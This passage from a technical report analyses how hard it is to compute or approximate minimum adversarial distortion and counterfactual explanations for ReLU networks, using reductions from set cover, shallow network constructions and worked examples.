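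Smallest counterfactuals are easy to confuse with irreducible ones. In a survey of complexity results, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists counterfactuals as computable in polynomial time for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when an input rises. The on/off network is monotonic, and its smallest counterfactual is a smallest set cover. So unless P = NP, the entry can only be right for irreducible sets of changes.

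### Approximation results since 2025

Artelt and colleagues describe the theorem of Weng and colleagues as an exception in a literature almost entirely about exact computation. Two papers from 2026, one of them by Artelt and colleagues, give hardness results that look far stronger than the theorem's logarithmic bound.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest change within any bounded factor unless P = NP. They take a logical formula that is false when all its variables are true and translate it into a network. The starting input is all ones, and changing a feature means switching it to 0. An adversarial example then exists only if the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm with any finite guarantee would have to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025)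 likewise traces the hardness of its explanation problems to deciding whether a model puts every input in the same class.

In the set-cover networks, by contrast, an adversarial example always exists, because switching on every input chooses every set. This guarantee does not make a reasonable approximation possible. This report's argument for that adapts a trick that Bassan and colleagues use for a related problem. It starts with a formula with v variables that is false when they are all 0. The network takes these variables and K extra inputs, and its output is positive if either the formula is true or all the extra inputs are on. Starting from all zeros, switching on the extra inputs always makes the output positive, at distance K. If the formula is satisfiable, r0 is at most v, and otherwise it is exactly K.

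A single neuron can check whether all K extra inputs are on, so K can be much larger than N. Choosing K greater than v times N^c shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of N^c for any constant c. Theorem A.12 is therefore correct but very weak for general networks with on/off inputs. The set-cover proof still shows that the problem is hard to approximate for monotonic networks, which these padded networks generally aren't.

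Many programs minimize the squared error from a target output plus a cost for the changes, instead of requiring the network to reach the target. For 0/1 inputs and one hidden layer, Artelt and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum for this objective, for any polynomial p, unless P = NP. Here n is the number of nodes in the network.

Their network outputs 0 on inputs that encode a satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula and at least M on all others, where M is an enormous number that can be written in polynomially many digits. If the formula is satisfiable, the minimum is at most the penalty for changing the input, while any other input has a squared error of at least M². An algorithm with the stated guarantee would therefore have to find a satisfying assignment. But the exponential factor comes from the penalty M for missing the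 target, so it doesn't mean that an algorithm would find a counterfactual exponentially farther away than the nearest one.

The approximation factor is logarithmic for a version of the problem that covers a whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that, when altered, changes a classifier's predictions often enough on average, rather than on one chosen input. If the features are statistically independent, each additional feature helps less as the set grows, and a greedy algorithm gets within a factor of O(ln |D|) of the minimum, where |D| is the number of data points. They also prove a matching lower bound without assuming independence.

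Exact computation is still possible on particular networks. Ignatiev and colleagues used general-purpose optimization solvers to compute a type of counterfactual that guarantees the new class across a whole region of inputs, and found this efficient in practice on their benchmark ReLU networks and tree ensembles. Their method doesn't guarantee the fewest changes, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives one that does for sparse neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only a few features as input. Each group of features contributes separately to the score, so a set of features can change the class exactly when the largest shifts it can cause in each group add up to more than the current margin. The method searches for the smallest such set with a mixed-integer program, and the number of refinement rounds grows only linearly.

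## Networks with real-valued inputs

The on/off construction fails on real inputs because partial choices of several sets can add up to cover an element. Weng and colleagues avoid this in Theorem A.15, the appendix version of Theorem 3.1, by replacing the first network's sums with a maximum and a minimum. An element then counts as covered only if one input is large enough by itself.

### The construction

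The network again has one input uj for each of the d sets, and the starting input is again all zeros. Let δ = 1/d. The output takes three steps:

1. Each input goes through the function tj = −ReLU(δ − uj) + ReLU(uj − 1 + δ).
2. Each element i gets the value vi, the largest tj among the sets that contain i.
3. The output F is the smallest of v1, ..., vn.

The graph of the first function is a rising line with a flat stretch in the middle.

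| Input u | Value t | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below δ | u − δ, which is negative | the set is off |
| from δ to 1 − δ | 0 | the set is partly on, which counts for nothing |
| above 1 − δ | u − 1 + δ, which is positive | the set is on |

With 100 sets, the flat stretch runs from 0.01 to 0.99. With two sets it shrinks to the single point 1/2. (With one set there is nothing to choose, so assume d is at least 2.)

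The right-hand piece matters most, because it makes t positive exactly when u is above 1 − δ. On the flat piece, inputs such as one half add distance without making t positive. The left-hand piece only lowers the output at the starting input to −δ. The proof would still hold without it, since the starting input only has to satisfy F ≤ 0.

Katz and colleagues used almost the same function a year earlier, in the device that Sälzer and Lange showed to be faulty. Katz and colleagues' version adds the two ReLU terms instead of subtracting the first, and accepts any result between 0 and a small tolerance. The sum is 0 in the middle, so the device accepts inputs such as one half. The function in Theorem A.15 is also 0 in the middle, but this causes no problem there because an adversarial example needs an output strictly above 0.

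The repair by Sälzer and Lange would not work here. It uses the function |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Their problem can require an output of exactly 0, but the distortion problem can only require F > 0. Since F is continuous, any input with F > 0 has a small neighborhood of inputs with F > 0, so this condition cannot force inputs to be exactly 0 or 1, and some tolerance like δ is unavoidable.

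The maximum in the second step acts as an "or" and the minimum in the third as an "and", so every element must lie in at least one set that is on. On real inputs, the maximum also removes the convexity that made the first network easy. For example, if d = 2 and a single element lies in both sets, F is positive at (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), since 0.6 is above 1 − δ = 0.5, but not at their midpoint (0.3, 0.3). The region where F is positive is therefore not convex, and a single linear program can no longer find its nearest point.

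### Completeness and soundness

For completeness (Claim A.16), a cover of r sets gives an adversarial example within distance r. The example has input 1 for each of those r sets and 0 for the others, so its distance from the origin is r. Each set in the cover has t = 1 − 1 + δ = δ. Every element lies in at least one of these sets, so every vi is δ, and F = δ > 0.

Soundness (Claim A.17) is the statement that if every cover has more than αr sets, then no input within distance αr(1 − 1/d) makes F positive. Suppose some input y did.

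- The smallest vi is positive, so every vi is positive.
- So every element lies in some set j with tj > 0, which means yj > 1 − 1/d.
- Let Q be the collection of all sets j with yj > 1 − 1/d. Every element lies in one of them, so Q is a cover.
- Each set in Q contributes more than 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 size of y, so |Q|(1 − 1/d) is less than αr(1 − 1/d).

Dividing by 1 − 1/d gives |Q| < αr, which contradicts the assumption that every cover is larger than αr.

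The two halves don't quite fit the formal definition of the approximate problem (A.10), which requires that no adversarial example exist within αr. The soundness claim rules them out only within αr(1 − 1/d). Read literally, the claims prove a gap of α(1 − 1/d) instead of α. With 100 sets the difference is one percent, the same as the difference between ln n and the 0.99 ln n in the abstract.

The difference vanishes as d grows, so the o(1) term can absorb it. Hard instances require d to grow, because an algorithm can try all 2^d collections when the number of sets d is bounded.

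In fact nothing is lost even for small d, because the completeness claim is wasteful by the same factor. There is no need to raise the inputs of a cover all the way to 1. Anything above 1 − 1/d will do, so a smallest cover gives adversarial examples at every distance greater than OPT(1 − 1/d). The soundness argument shows that there are none at that distance or closer. Therefore

r0 = (1 − 1/d) · OPT

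exactly. An algorithm that approximates r0 within a factor α can divide its answer by 1 − 1/d, which it knows from the number of inputs, and has OPT within the same factor α. (The exact formula is worked out here; Weng and colleagues state only the two claims.)

### The three-set example

For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, d = 3 and δ = 1/3. The flat stretch runs from 1/3 to 2/3.

| Inputs | Distance | Values of t | Output |
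| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 |
| (0.34, 0.34, 0.34) | 1.02 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2/3, 2/3, 0) | 1.33 | 0, 0, −1/3 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 1.4 | 1/30, 1/30, −1/3 | 1/30 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the first set is on and covers elements 1 and 2, but element 3 lies only in the other two sets. Element 3 has the value −1/3, which is the minimum and therefore the output.

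The input (0.34, 0.34, 0.34), at distance 1.02, was an adversarial example for the network with sums, but here its output is exactly 0. The output is also 0 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though that input is farther from the origin than (0.7, 0.7, 0), which is an adversarial example. The minimum distortion is 4/3, or two thirds of OPT. No input at distance exactly 4/3 makes F positive, but at every greater distance some input does.

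The factor is as low as 2/3 only because there are just three sets. In the bit-string instance with 1,023 elements and 1,023 sets, OPT is 10 and r0 is about 9.99. For the network with sums, r0 was just under 2 on the same instance.

### Inputs below 0 or above 1

Both claims cover only inputs y with entries between 0 and 1, but the definition of the problem lets y be any real vector. Completeness still holds, because the adversarial example it produces lies in the smaller range. But if a nearer adversarial example existed outside that range, say at (−0.2, 1.1, 0), soundness would fail and the theorem would be false for the problem as defined.

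The paper also describes the first function by cases that give 0 whenever u is outside the intervals [0, δ] and [1 − δ, 1]. But the ReLU formula gives 2 − 1 + δ = 1 + δ at u = 2 and −1 − δ at u = −1, not 0. The formula is the correct definition to use because the network consists of ReLU neurons.

With the formula, the soundness proof works unchanged for all real inputs. It uses only two facts, both of which hold on the whole real line: t is positive exactly when u is above 1 − δ, and inputs outside Q contribute at least 0 to the ℓ1 size. A negative input adds distance and lowers t. An input above 1 raises t more than necessary and adds more distance than an input just above 1 − δ.

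So r0 is the same whether the inputs range over all real numbers or only over [0, 1]. The hardness result therefore also applies to classifiers whose inputs have a fixed range, as pixel intensities and many other features do.

### Maxima and minima from ReLU neurons

Weng and colleagues treat the maximum as if it were the activation function of a neuron, and do the same with the minimum. Neither is a ReLU neuron, and the theorem is about ReLU networks, so the proof needs a further step that the paper leaves out. For two numbers the step is short:

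max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a),

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The term a outside the ReLU in these formulas has to pass through the ReLU layer unchanged. Some definitions of a network allow neurons with no activation function, and one such neuron can carry a. In a strict ReLU network, two neurons can carry it, because a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), as in Bollig's three-neuron maximum. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) also starts from such blocks to compute the maximum of more than two numbers. To find the largest of k numbers, a network can compare them in pairs, then compare the larger numbers from each pair, and so on until one remains. This takes about log2 k rounds, each with its own hidden layer.

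A reduction must also produce its network in polynomial time. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) includes an algorithm that constructs a network for the maximum or minimum of m weighted sums in time polynomial in m and the number of inputs. The cover network needs one such network for each element and then another for the minimum over elements, so it can be built in polynomial time.

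The tournaments get deeper as the instance grows, so the proof gives no fixed number of hidden layers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly cites the theorem as a result about deep networks with arbitrarily many hidden layers. (A maximum of k numbers never strictly requires more than two hidden layers, but the two-layer network that Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, constructs has a width of 2^O(k log k), which is too large to write down in polynomial time when k is large.)

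The extra neurons also make N larger than n, but the hard set-cover instances have few sets, so ln N is only slightly larger than ln n.

### The first layer is unnecessary

The maximum already prevents fractions from adding up, which raises the question of what the first function is for. It turns out that the proof doesn't need it. (The rest of this subsection is worked out here.)

Let m(x) be the minimum, over all elements, of the largest raw input xj among the sets that contain the element. Equivalently, m(x) is the largest threshold t for which the sets with xj ≥ t form a cover.

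Now let

F(x) = m(x) − 1.

At the origin, F = −1. For any other input, F is positive exactly when the sets with xj > 1 cover every element. Both directions of the reduction follow from this equivalence.

- If r sets form a cover, raising their inputs to 1 + η, for any small η > 0, makes F = η. The distance is r(1 + η), which is as close to r as we like.
- If F(x) > 0, the inputs above 1 belong to a cover, which has at least OPT sets. So the ℓ1 size of x is greater than OPT.

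Therefore r0 = OPT, with no factor of 1 − 1/d.

The function t never decreases, so applying it to several numbers and taking the largest result is the same as applying it to the largest number. The same holds for the smallest. The output of the original network is therefore t(m(x)), and a single copy of t at the end could replace the d copies at the front. That copy would only determine how large m(x) must be for the output to be positive. This threshold is 1 − 1/d in the original network and 1 in the simpler one.

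The threshold does matter if the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, because no input can then exceed 1 and the simpler network would have no adversarial example. A lower threshold fixes this. For example, if F(x) = m(x) − 1/2, then r0 is OPT/2, so doubling an algorithm's estimate of r0 gives an estimate of OPT.

For the three-set example, the whole network fits on a few lines:

a = x1 + ReLU(x3 − x1)

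b = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

c = x2 + ReLU(x3 − x2)

p = a − ReLU(a − b)

F = p − ReLU(p − c) − 1

The numbers a, b and c are the values of the three elements, p is the smaller of a and b, and the last line takes the minimum of p and c and subtracts 1. Since any two of these sets form a cover, m(x) is the second-largest input. The output is positive exactly when at least two inputs are above 1, so r0 = 2.

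The simpler network also shows what a certifier is up against. Fast-Lin, one of the two certifiers in the paper by Weng and colleagues, computes an upper bound on the output over a whole ball around the starting input. If the bound shows that the class can't change, it tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. For a cover network, the true maximum of F within ℓ1 distance r of the origin is

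r/OPT − 1.

Dividing r equally among the inputs for a smallest cover gives m(x) = r/OPT. No point within distance r gives a larger value. If m(x) = s > 0, the sets whose inputs are at least s form a cover, so those inputs contribute at least s · OPT to the distance, and s is at most r/OPT. Finding the worst output in a ball of known radius is therefore exactly as hard as finding OPT.

To get its bound quickly, Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU that could be either on or off by two parallel lines, one above the ReLU and one below. If the value z entering the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

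uz/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l).

On the five-line network above, with the loose linear terms kept exact, this gives F ≤ 0.85r − 1 within distance r, while the true maximum is 0.5r − 1. Fast-Lin would therefore certify a radius of about 1.18 instead of 2, an approximation ratio of 1.7. Most of the loss comes from treating the three maxima separately, because the lines allow each one to be large by changing a different input, although all three changes share the same limit r.

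Raising an input never lowers the output of a cover network. The hardness result therefore holds even for classifiers that are monotonic on real inputs, such as a credit model in which a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

### Where the logarithm is exact

On cover networks, an efficient algorithm can approximate the minimum distortion about as well as the theorem allows. In the simpler version, r0 = OPT, so any approximation algorithm for set cover also approximates the distortion, with the same guarantee.

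The greedy set-cover algorithm can be used as an attack. It finds a cover and raises the inputs for the sets in that cover slightly above 1, which gives an adversarial example at most about ln n times as far away as the nearest one. The fractional optimum gives a certified lower bound that is within about the same factor of the true minimum. For the three-set example this bound is 1.5, which is tighter than Fast-Lin's 1.18. Since r0 is a whole number on these networks, we can round 1.5 up to 2, the correct value.

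The two methods can fail on different instances.

| Instance | r0 | Greedy attack | Fractional certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bit strings, 1,023 elements | 10 | 10 | just under 2 |
| two rows, 2,046 elements | 2 | 10 | 2 |

On the bit strings, each greedy step covers just over half of what is left, and no cover is smaller than the greedy one, so the attack is optimal while the certificate is too low by a factor of five. On the two rows, the certificate is exact and the attack's distortion is too large. (Both comparisons were calculated for this report.) Running both methods gives an interval that contains r0, but the interval doesn't show which end equals r0 in either case.

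In the other direction, a better guarantee on cover networks would give a better guarantee for set cover, which Dinur and Steurer showed is impossible unless P = NP. So ln n, where n is the number of elements, is the optimal ratio for the ℓ1 distortion of cover networks, just as Melder describes it as optimal for set cover. Theorem A.15 can therefore be improved for cover networks only in lower-order terms.

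The minimum distortion of some cover networks is easier to approximate than in the worst case. According to algnotes.info's *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, the greedy cover is at most H(k) times the optimum, where k is the size of the largest set and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. In the network, k is the largest number of elements that any single input helps to cover. If no input feeds into more than three of the maxima, the greedy attack is within a factor of 11/6 of the nearest adversarial example, no matter how many elements there are. The hard instances have large sets, so the 11/6 bound does not apply to them.

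The same guarantee covers sets with different costs, where the greedy algorithm picks the set with the most newly covered elements per unit of cost. This corresponds to a network whose inputs have different thresholds. If we divide each xj by a positive cost cj before taking the maximum, an input has to rise above cj instead of 1, and r0 becomes the cost of the cheapest cover. So the logarithm remains the right answer when some features take a larger change than others to have an effect. (The translation to networks is worked out here.)

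Slower algorithms can beat the logarithm on cover networks, with the same trade-off between running time and accuracy as for set cover.

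## Networks with one or two hidden layers

The tournaments in the published network make it deeper as the set-cover instance grows. The network's first function takes one hidden layer. If no element lies in more than f sets, the maxima add ⌈log2 f⌉ layers (the brackets mean rounding up), and the minimum over the n elements adds ⌈log2 n⌉. The three-set example therefore has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hidden layers. In the bit-string instance with 1,023 elements, each element lies in 512 sets, so the network has 1 + 9 + 10 = 20 hidden layers.

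One might hope that shallow networks are easier, at least if an approximate answer will do.

In the worst case, minimum adversarial distortion is no easier to approximate for networks with one or two hidden layers. The set-cover reduction uses a deeper network only because of the way it computes maxima. Since 2025, researchers have found much shallower networks that compute exact maxima, but the reduction does not need exact maxima, and without them a single hidden layer is enough to prove the full logarithmic hardness factor.

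### How many layers an exact maximum takes

One hidden layer can compute the larger of two numbers, but Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu showed that it can't compute the largest of three. The output of a network with one hidden layer bends along whole hyperplanes, where its neurons switch on or off. The maximum of x1, x2 and x3 bends along the hyperplane x1 = x2 only where x3 is smaller than both, so the bend stops partway, which one hidden layer can't produce.

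Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs takes ⌈log2 n⌉ hidden layers, and Christoph Hertrich, Basu and two co-authors conjectured that this was the best possible. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted the conjecture with a network that finds the largest of five numbers in two hidden layers, where pairing takes three. Kilian Rueß and colleagues then used computer searches to extend the two-layer result to ten numbers and later to twelve, and Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently used them to reach eight. In August 2026, Wang and Basu still described it as completely open whether some constant number of layers is always enough.

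Two months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any number of inputs. Every function that a ReLU network computes is a signed sum of maxima of weighted sums, so two hidden layers can compute exactly what any deeper network computes.

| Construction | Hidden layers for n numbers | For 1,023 numbers |
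| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairing | ⌈log2 n⌉ | 10 |
| Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | ⌈log3(n − 2)⌉ + 1 | 8 |
| Rueß and colleagues, 2026 | ⌈log6(n/2)⌉ + 1 | 5 |
| Brunck and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The two-layer constructions combine blocks of the form max(A, B), where A and B are sums of pairwise maxima or plain weighted sums. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima and the second compares A with B. Each block has bends that the maximum of n numbers doesn't have, but these cancel when the blocks are added and subtracted in the right combination. Brunck and colleagues find a combination that equals the maximum of n numbers except for a remainder made of maxima of fewer numbers, which they then handle in the same way.

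For six numbers, Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a combination that a patient reader can verify without a computer. Put the numbers at the corners of a hexagon, and take the larger of every two neighbors and of every two numbers that are two steps apart. Form 39 particular differences of these twelve maxima, and add up their absolute values, 21 with a plus sign and 18 with a minus sign. Adding twice the sum of the six neighbor maxima gives exactly 12 times the largest number. The resulting network has 17 neurons in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second. (Pairing needs three layers for six numbers, but only 17 neurons in total.)

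These networks use fractional weights. With integer weights, Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho had already proved that computing the maximum of n numbers takes ⌈log2 n⌉ hidden layers. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks how much of this obstacle remains if the network may compute a multiple of the maximum instead. For six numbers, two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum but not the maximum itself, and for seven numbers the smallest possible multiple is either two or six. This distinction doesn't affect adversarial distortion, because multiplying F by a positive number never changes its sign and so leaves r0 the same.

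The size of the networks is a more serious problem. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that some network with two hidden layers computes the cover function m(x) − 1 from the previous section exactly, so its r0 is OPT. But the known general constructions are too wide for a polynomial-time reduction. Zimmermann's formula gives a second layer of 315,872 neurons for six numbers. Myrisiotis uses only 41, so the formula gives far more than necessary at that size. Zimmermann leaves open whether much smaller networks exist for large n.

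Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a layer of about n²/8 neurons to compute the maximum of n numbers. The maximum has a bend for every pair of inputs, where the two are tied for the largest. A narrow first layer lacks the bends for many pairs, and a theorem about triangles in graphs then guarantees that it lacks all three bends for some three inputs. For suitable values of the other inputs, the first layer is linear in those three, so the one remaining hidden layer would have to compute their maximum, which is impossible. According to Zimmermann, Shunqi Lu has since raised the bound to n(n − 1)/2 − ⌊4n/3⌋ neurons in the first layer (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), which is 521,389 neurons for 1,023 numbers.

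### Two hidden layers without exact maxima

The reduction uses only the sign of F, so the network doesn't have to compute the maximum m(x) exactly. Suppose its output differs from m(x) − 1 by at most 0.1 at all relevant points. Wherever the output is positive, m(x) is above 0.9, so the distance is above 0.9 · OPT. The output is also positive wherever m(x) is above 1.1, which first happens at a distance just over 1.1 · OPT. So r0 is within ten percent of OPT.

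A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, by a classical theorem that *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* cites. But the theorem does not guarantee a polynomial number of neurons, so the reduction needs an explicit network. The two networks below were constructed for this report and are not in the papers.

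Start with two hidden layers. Choose a number M > 0. For each set j, let

aj = ReLU(xj − 1).

For each element i, let

bi = ReLU(1 − M · (sum of the aj whose sets contain i)).

The output is

F = 1/2 − (b1 + ... + bn).

The first layer has one neuron for each set and the second has one for each element, so N = n + d. At the origin every aj is 0 and every bi is 1, so F = 1/2 − n, which is negative.

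To show completeness, we raise the inputs for the sets in a smallest cover to 1 + 1/M. Each of these sets then has aj = 1/M. Every element lies in at least one of them, so every bi is 0 and F = 1/2. The distance is (1 + 1/M) · OPT.

For soundness, suppose F(x) > 0. The bi add up to less than 1/2, so none of them can be 1. Every element therefore lies in some set with aj > 0, which means xj > 1. The sets with xj > 1 form a cover, there are at least OPT of them, and each contributes more than 1 to the distance. Therefore

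OPT ≤ r0 ≤ (1 + 1/M) · OPT.

This network uses the sum of the aj instead of their maximum. A sum made the on/off network fail on real inputs, because three inputs of one half could add up to a cover. Here the first layer removes everything up to 1 before the second layer adds, so an input contributes nothing until its set is fully on. Inputs can still share the small amount above 1 needed to bring the bi down to zero, but this changes the distance by at most OPT/M.

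Since OPT is at most d, setting M = d + 1 makes that error less than 1, so rounding r0 down gives OPT exactly. In the three-set example with M = 10, r0 is 2.15.

This network is also monotonic, since raising an input never lowers F. Monotonic classifiers with two hidden layers and real inputs are therefore still hard to analyze. If the inputs must lie between 0 and 1, replacing xj − 1 with xj − 1/2 and taking M ≥ 2 puts r0 between OPT/2 and (1/2 + 1/M) · OPT.

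### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer can't filter its inputs before adding them. It can, however, subtract a penalty for every input that isn't close to 0 or 1. The distance from a number x to the nearer of 0 and 1 is a sum of four ReLUs:

dist(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Its graph is a W with its two low points at 0 and 1. (For x = 0.7 the terms are 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.3.)

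Take the hidden neurons of the on/off network,

hi = ReLU(1 − sum of the inputs whose sets contain i),

and let

F = 1/2 − (h1 + ... + hn) − B · (dist(x1) + ... + dist(xd)),

where B is at least 1. All the ReLUs act directly on weighted sums of the inputs, so there is one hidden layer, with N = n + 4d neurons. At the origin F is again 1/2 − n.

If we set the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 and the others to 0, every hi and every penalty is 0, so F = 1/2. This gives r0 ≤ OPT.

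The other direction takes a little more care. Suppose F(x) > 0, and let D be the sum of all the dist(xj). Then

h1 + ... + hn + B · D < 1/2.

- In particular D < 1/(2B), which is at most 1/2. So every input is less than 1/2 away from 0 or 1, and we can round it to the nearer of the two. The rounding changes the inputs by D in total.
- The sets whose inputs round to 1 form a cover. Suppose they missed an element i. All the inputs for sets containing i would then round to 0, so they would add up to at most D, and hi would be at least 1 − D. But then hi + B · D would be at least 1 + (B − 1) · D, which is at least 1, and the total has to stay below 1/2.
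- So at least OPT inputs round to 1. Before the rounding, the ℓ1 size of x was smaller by at most D, so it was more than OPT − 1/(2B).

Therefore

OPT − 1/(2B) ≤ r0 ≤ OPT.

To cover an element with fractions, an attacker has to move the inputs by a total of nearly 1. When B ≥ 1, the penalty for this is at least as large as the gain on that element. The same fractions may help many other elements, but a single uncovered element is enough to keep F negative.

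With B = 1, rounding r0 up gives OPT. An algorithm that approximates r0 within a factor α therefore approximates OPT within α, apart from an additive error of 1/2, which is negligible as α grows with the instance. So the logarithmic hardness holds for networks with one hidden layer.

The table compares the two networks on the three-set example, with M = 10 and B = 1.

| Inputs | Distance | Output, two hidden layers | Output, one hidden layer |
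| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 1.8 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.1, 1.1, 0) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At (1, 1, 0), the inputs sum to 1 for elements 1 and 3 and to 2 for element 2, so every hi is 0. The penalty is also 0, and the one-layer network outputs 1/2. The output is still positive slightly closer to the origin, down to a distance of 1.75, where it is exactly 0 at (0.875, 0.875, 0). The fractional cover (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) also makes every hi 0, but its penalty is 1.5.

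The one-layer network is not monotonic. Raising the third input of (1, 1, 0) to 1/2 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, even though it only adds to the coverage. The network still works unchanged when inputs are restricted to [0, 1], since its adversarial examples at distance OPT consist of zeros and ones. It can also be smaller under this restriction, because one neuron can compute the sum of all the inputs and each set then needs only the neuron ReLU(xj − 1/2), for a total of n + d + 1 neurons.

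(Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is already NP-hard, but that question is trivial for cover networks, which always have an adversarial example within distance d.)

### Shallow networks that are easy

With no hidden layers, the formula for linear classifiers gives r0 directly, so one hidden layer is the least that hardness can need.

The minimum distortion is also easy to compute for many networks with one hidden layer, depending largely on the signs of the output weights. (The results in the next three paragraphs are derived here.) If no output weight is positive, F is concave, so the region where F is positive is convex, and a linear program finds the nearest point in it. The earlier on/off network on real inputs is an example.

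If no output weight is negative, F is convex, and the ℓ1 problem is even simpler. A convex function takes its largest value over a ball at one of the corners, and at each corner of an ℓ1 ball only one input has changed. We can therefore solve the problem by raising and lowering each input by itself to find the smallest change that makes F positive, which takes 2d searches along a line.

Hard networks with one hidden layer must therefore have output weights of both signs. Suppose p neurons have positive output weights. For each guess about which of them are on, we get a concave function by replacing those neurons with their weighted sums and dropping the other positive-weight neurons. F is the maximum of these 2^p concave functions, so solving 2^p linear programs gives r0 exactly, and the problem can be hard only if p grows faster than the logarithm of the network's size. In the one-layer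 cover network, only the neurons ReLU(xj − 1/2) have positive output weights. There is one for each of the d sets, so the 2^d guesses correspond to the 2^d possible collections of sets.

A small number of inputs also makes shallow networks tractable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that N neurons in one hidden layer divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about N^d regions, and an algorithm can list them all. Solving one linear program in each region gives r0. For three or four inputs this takes polynomial time, but it is impractical for a wide network. They also prove that, for networks built to be convex in their inputs, the largest rate at which an ℓ1 change can move the output is computable in polynomial time for any number of inputs.

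### Elements, sets and neurons

Theorem 3.1 states its bound in terms of the number of neurons, but its proof shows that the minimum distortion is hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n, where n is the number of elements in the set-cover instance. For real inputs, Weng and colleagues draw a hidden node for each element and each set, so the network as drawn already has n + d hidden nodes, where d is the number of sets.

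Restating the result in terms of N requires counting the neurons. In the published network, the first function takes two ReLUs for each set, and each pairwise comparison takes three. If we pad each list of numbers with repeats until its length is a power of two, the maxima take fewer than 6nd neurons and the minimum takes fewer than 6n. The whole network therefore has fewer than 14nd neurons.

For the bit-string instance, which has 1,023 elements and 1,023 sets, the counts are as follows. (The first row is for comparisons without padding, and with no neurons shared between elements.)

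| Network | Hidden layers | N | ln N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published, with pairwise comparisons | 20 | about 1.57 million | 14.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 2 | 2,046 | 7.6 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 5,115 | 8.5 |

Here ln n is 6.9. For the published network, ln N is more than twice that, so a factor of ln n is less than half of ln N.

In general, suppose the number of sets d is about n^c. The shallow networks have at most 5n neurons if c is at most 1, and at most 5n^c otherwise. The published network can have on the order of n^(1+c). Dividing ln n by ln N then gives the constant that remains in front of ln N for large instances:

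| Number of sets | Shallow networks | Published network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n^0.004 | 1 | 0.996 |
| n | 1 | 1/2 |
| n² | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The top row is for the hard instances with k = 500, which have at most n^0.004 sets. Increasing k brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 0, so even the published network rules out an approximation factor of (1 − ε) ln N for every fixed ε > 0. Theorem 3.1 is therefore correct as stated, with n as the number of neurons, but only because the hard instances have so few sets. If we knew only that d was at most some fixed power of n, the bound would still be logarithmic in N, but with an unknown constant factor. If d could grow faster than every power of n, ln N would outgrow ln n, and we could not conclude even a logarithmic bound in N.

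The shallow networks require much less of the instances. They keep the constant 1 whenever the number of sets is at most about the number of elements. Any network that computed the minimum over the elements exactly in two hidden layers would reduce the constant to 1/2 at best, because by Lu's bound it would need about n²/2 neurons for the minimum alone, which makes ln N about twice ln n.

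## The same network measured in other norms

The hardness proofs for real inputs have all measured changes in ℓ1. But a network has no norm built into it, so we can leave the cover network as it is and measure the distance to its nearest adversarial example differently. (Apart from the results credited to a source, the derivations in this section are worked out here.)

We use the simpler min-max network, F(x) = m(x) − 1, and again start from the origin. Every adversarial example has at least OPT inputs above 1, and raising the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 + η, for any η > 0, produces an adversarial example. These two facts determine the minimum distortion in each norm.

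- In ℓ0, an adversarial example changes at least OPT inputs, and a smallest cover changes exactly OPT. So r0 = OPT.
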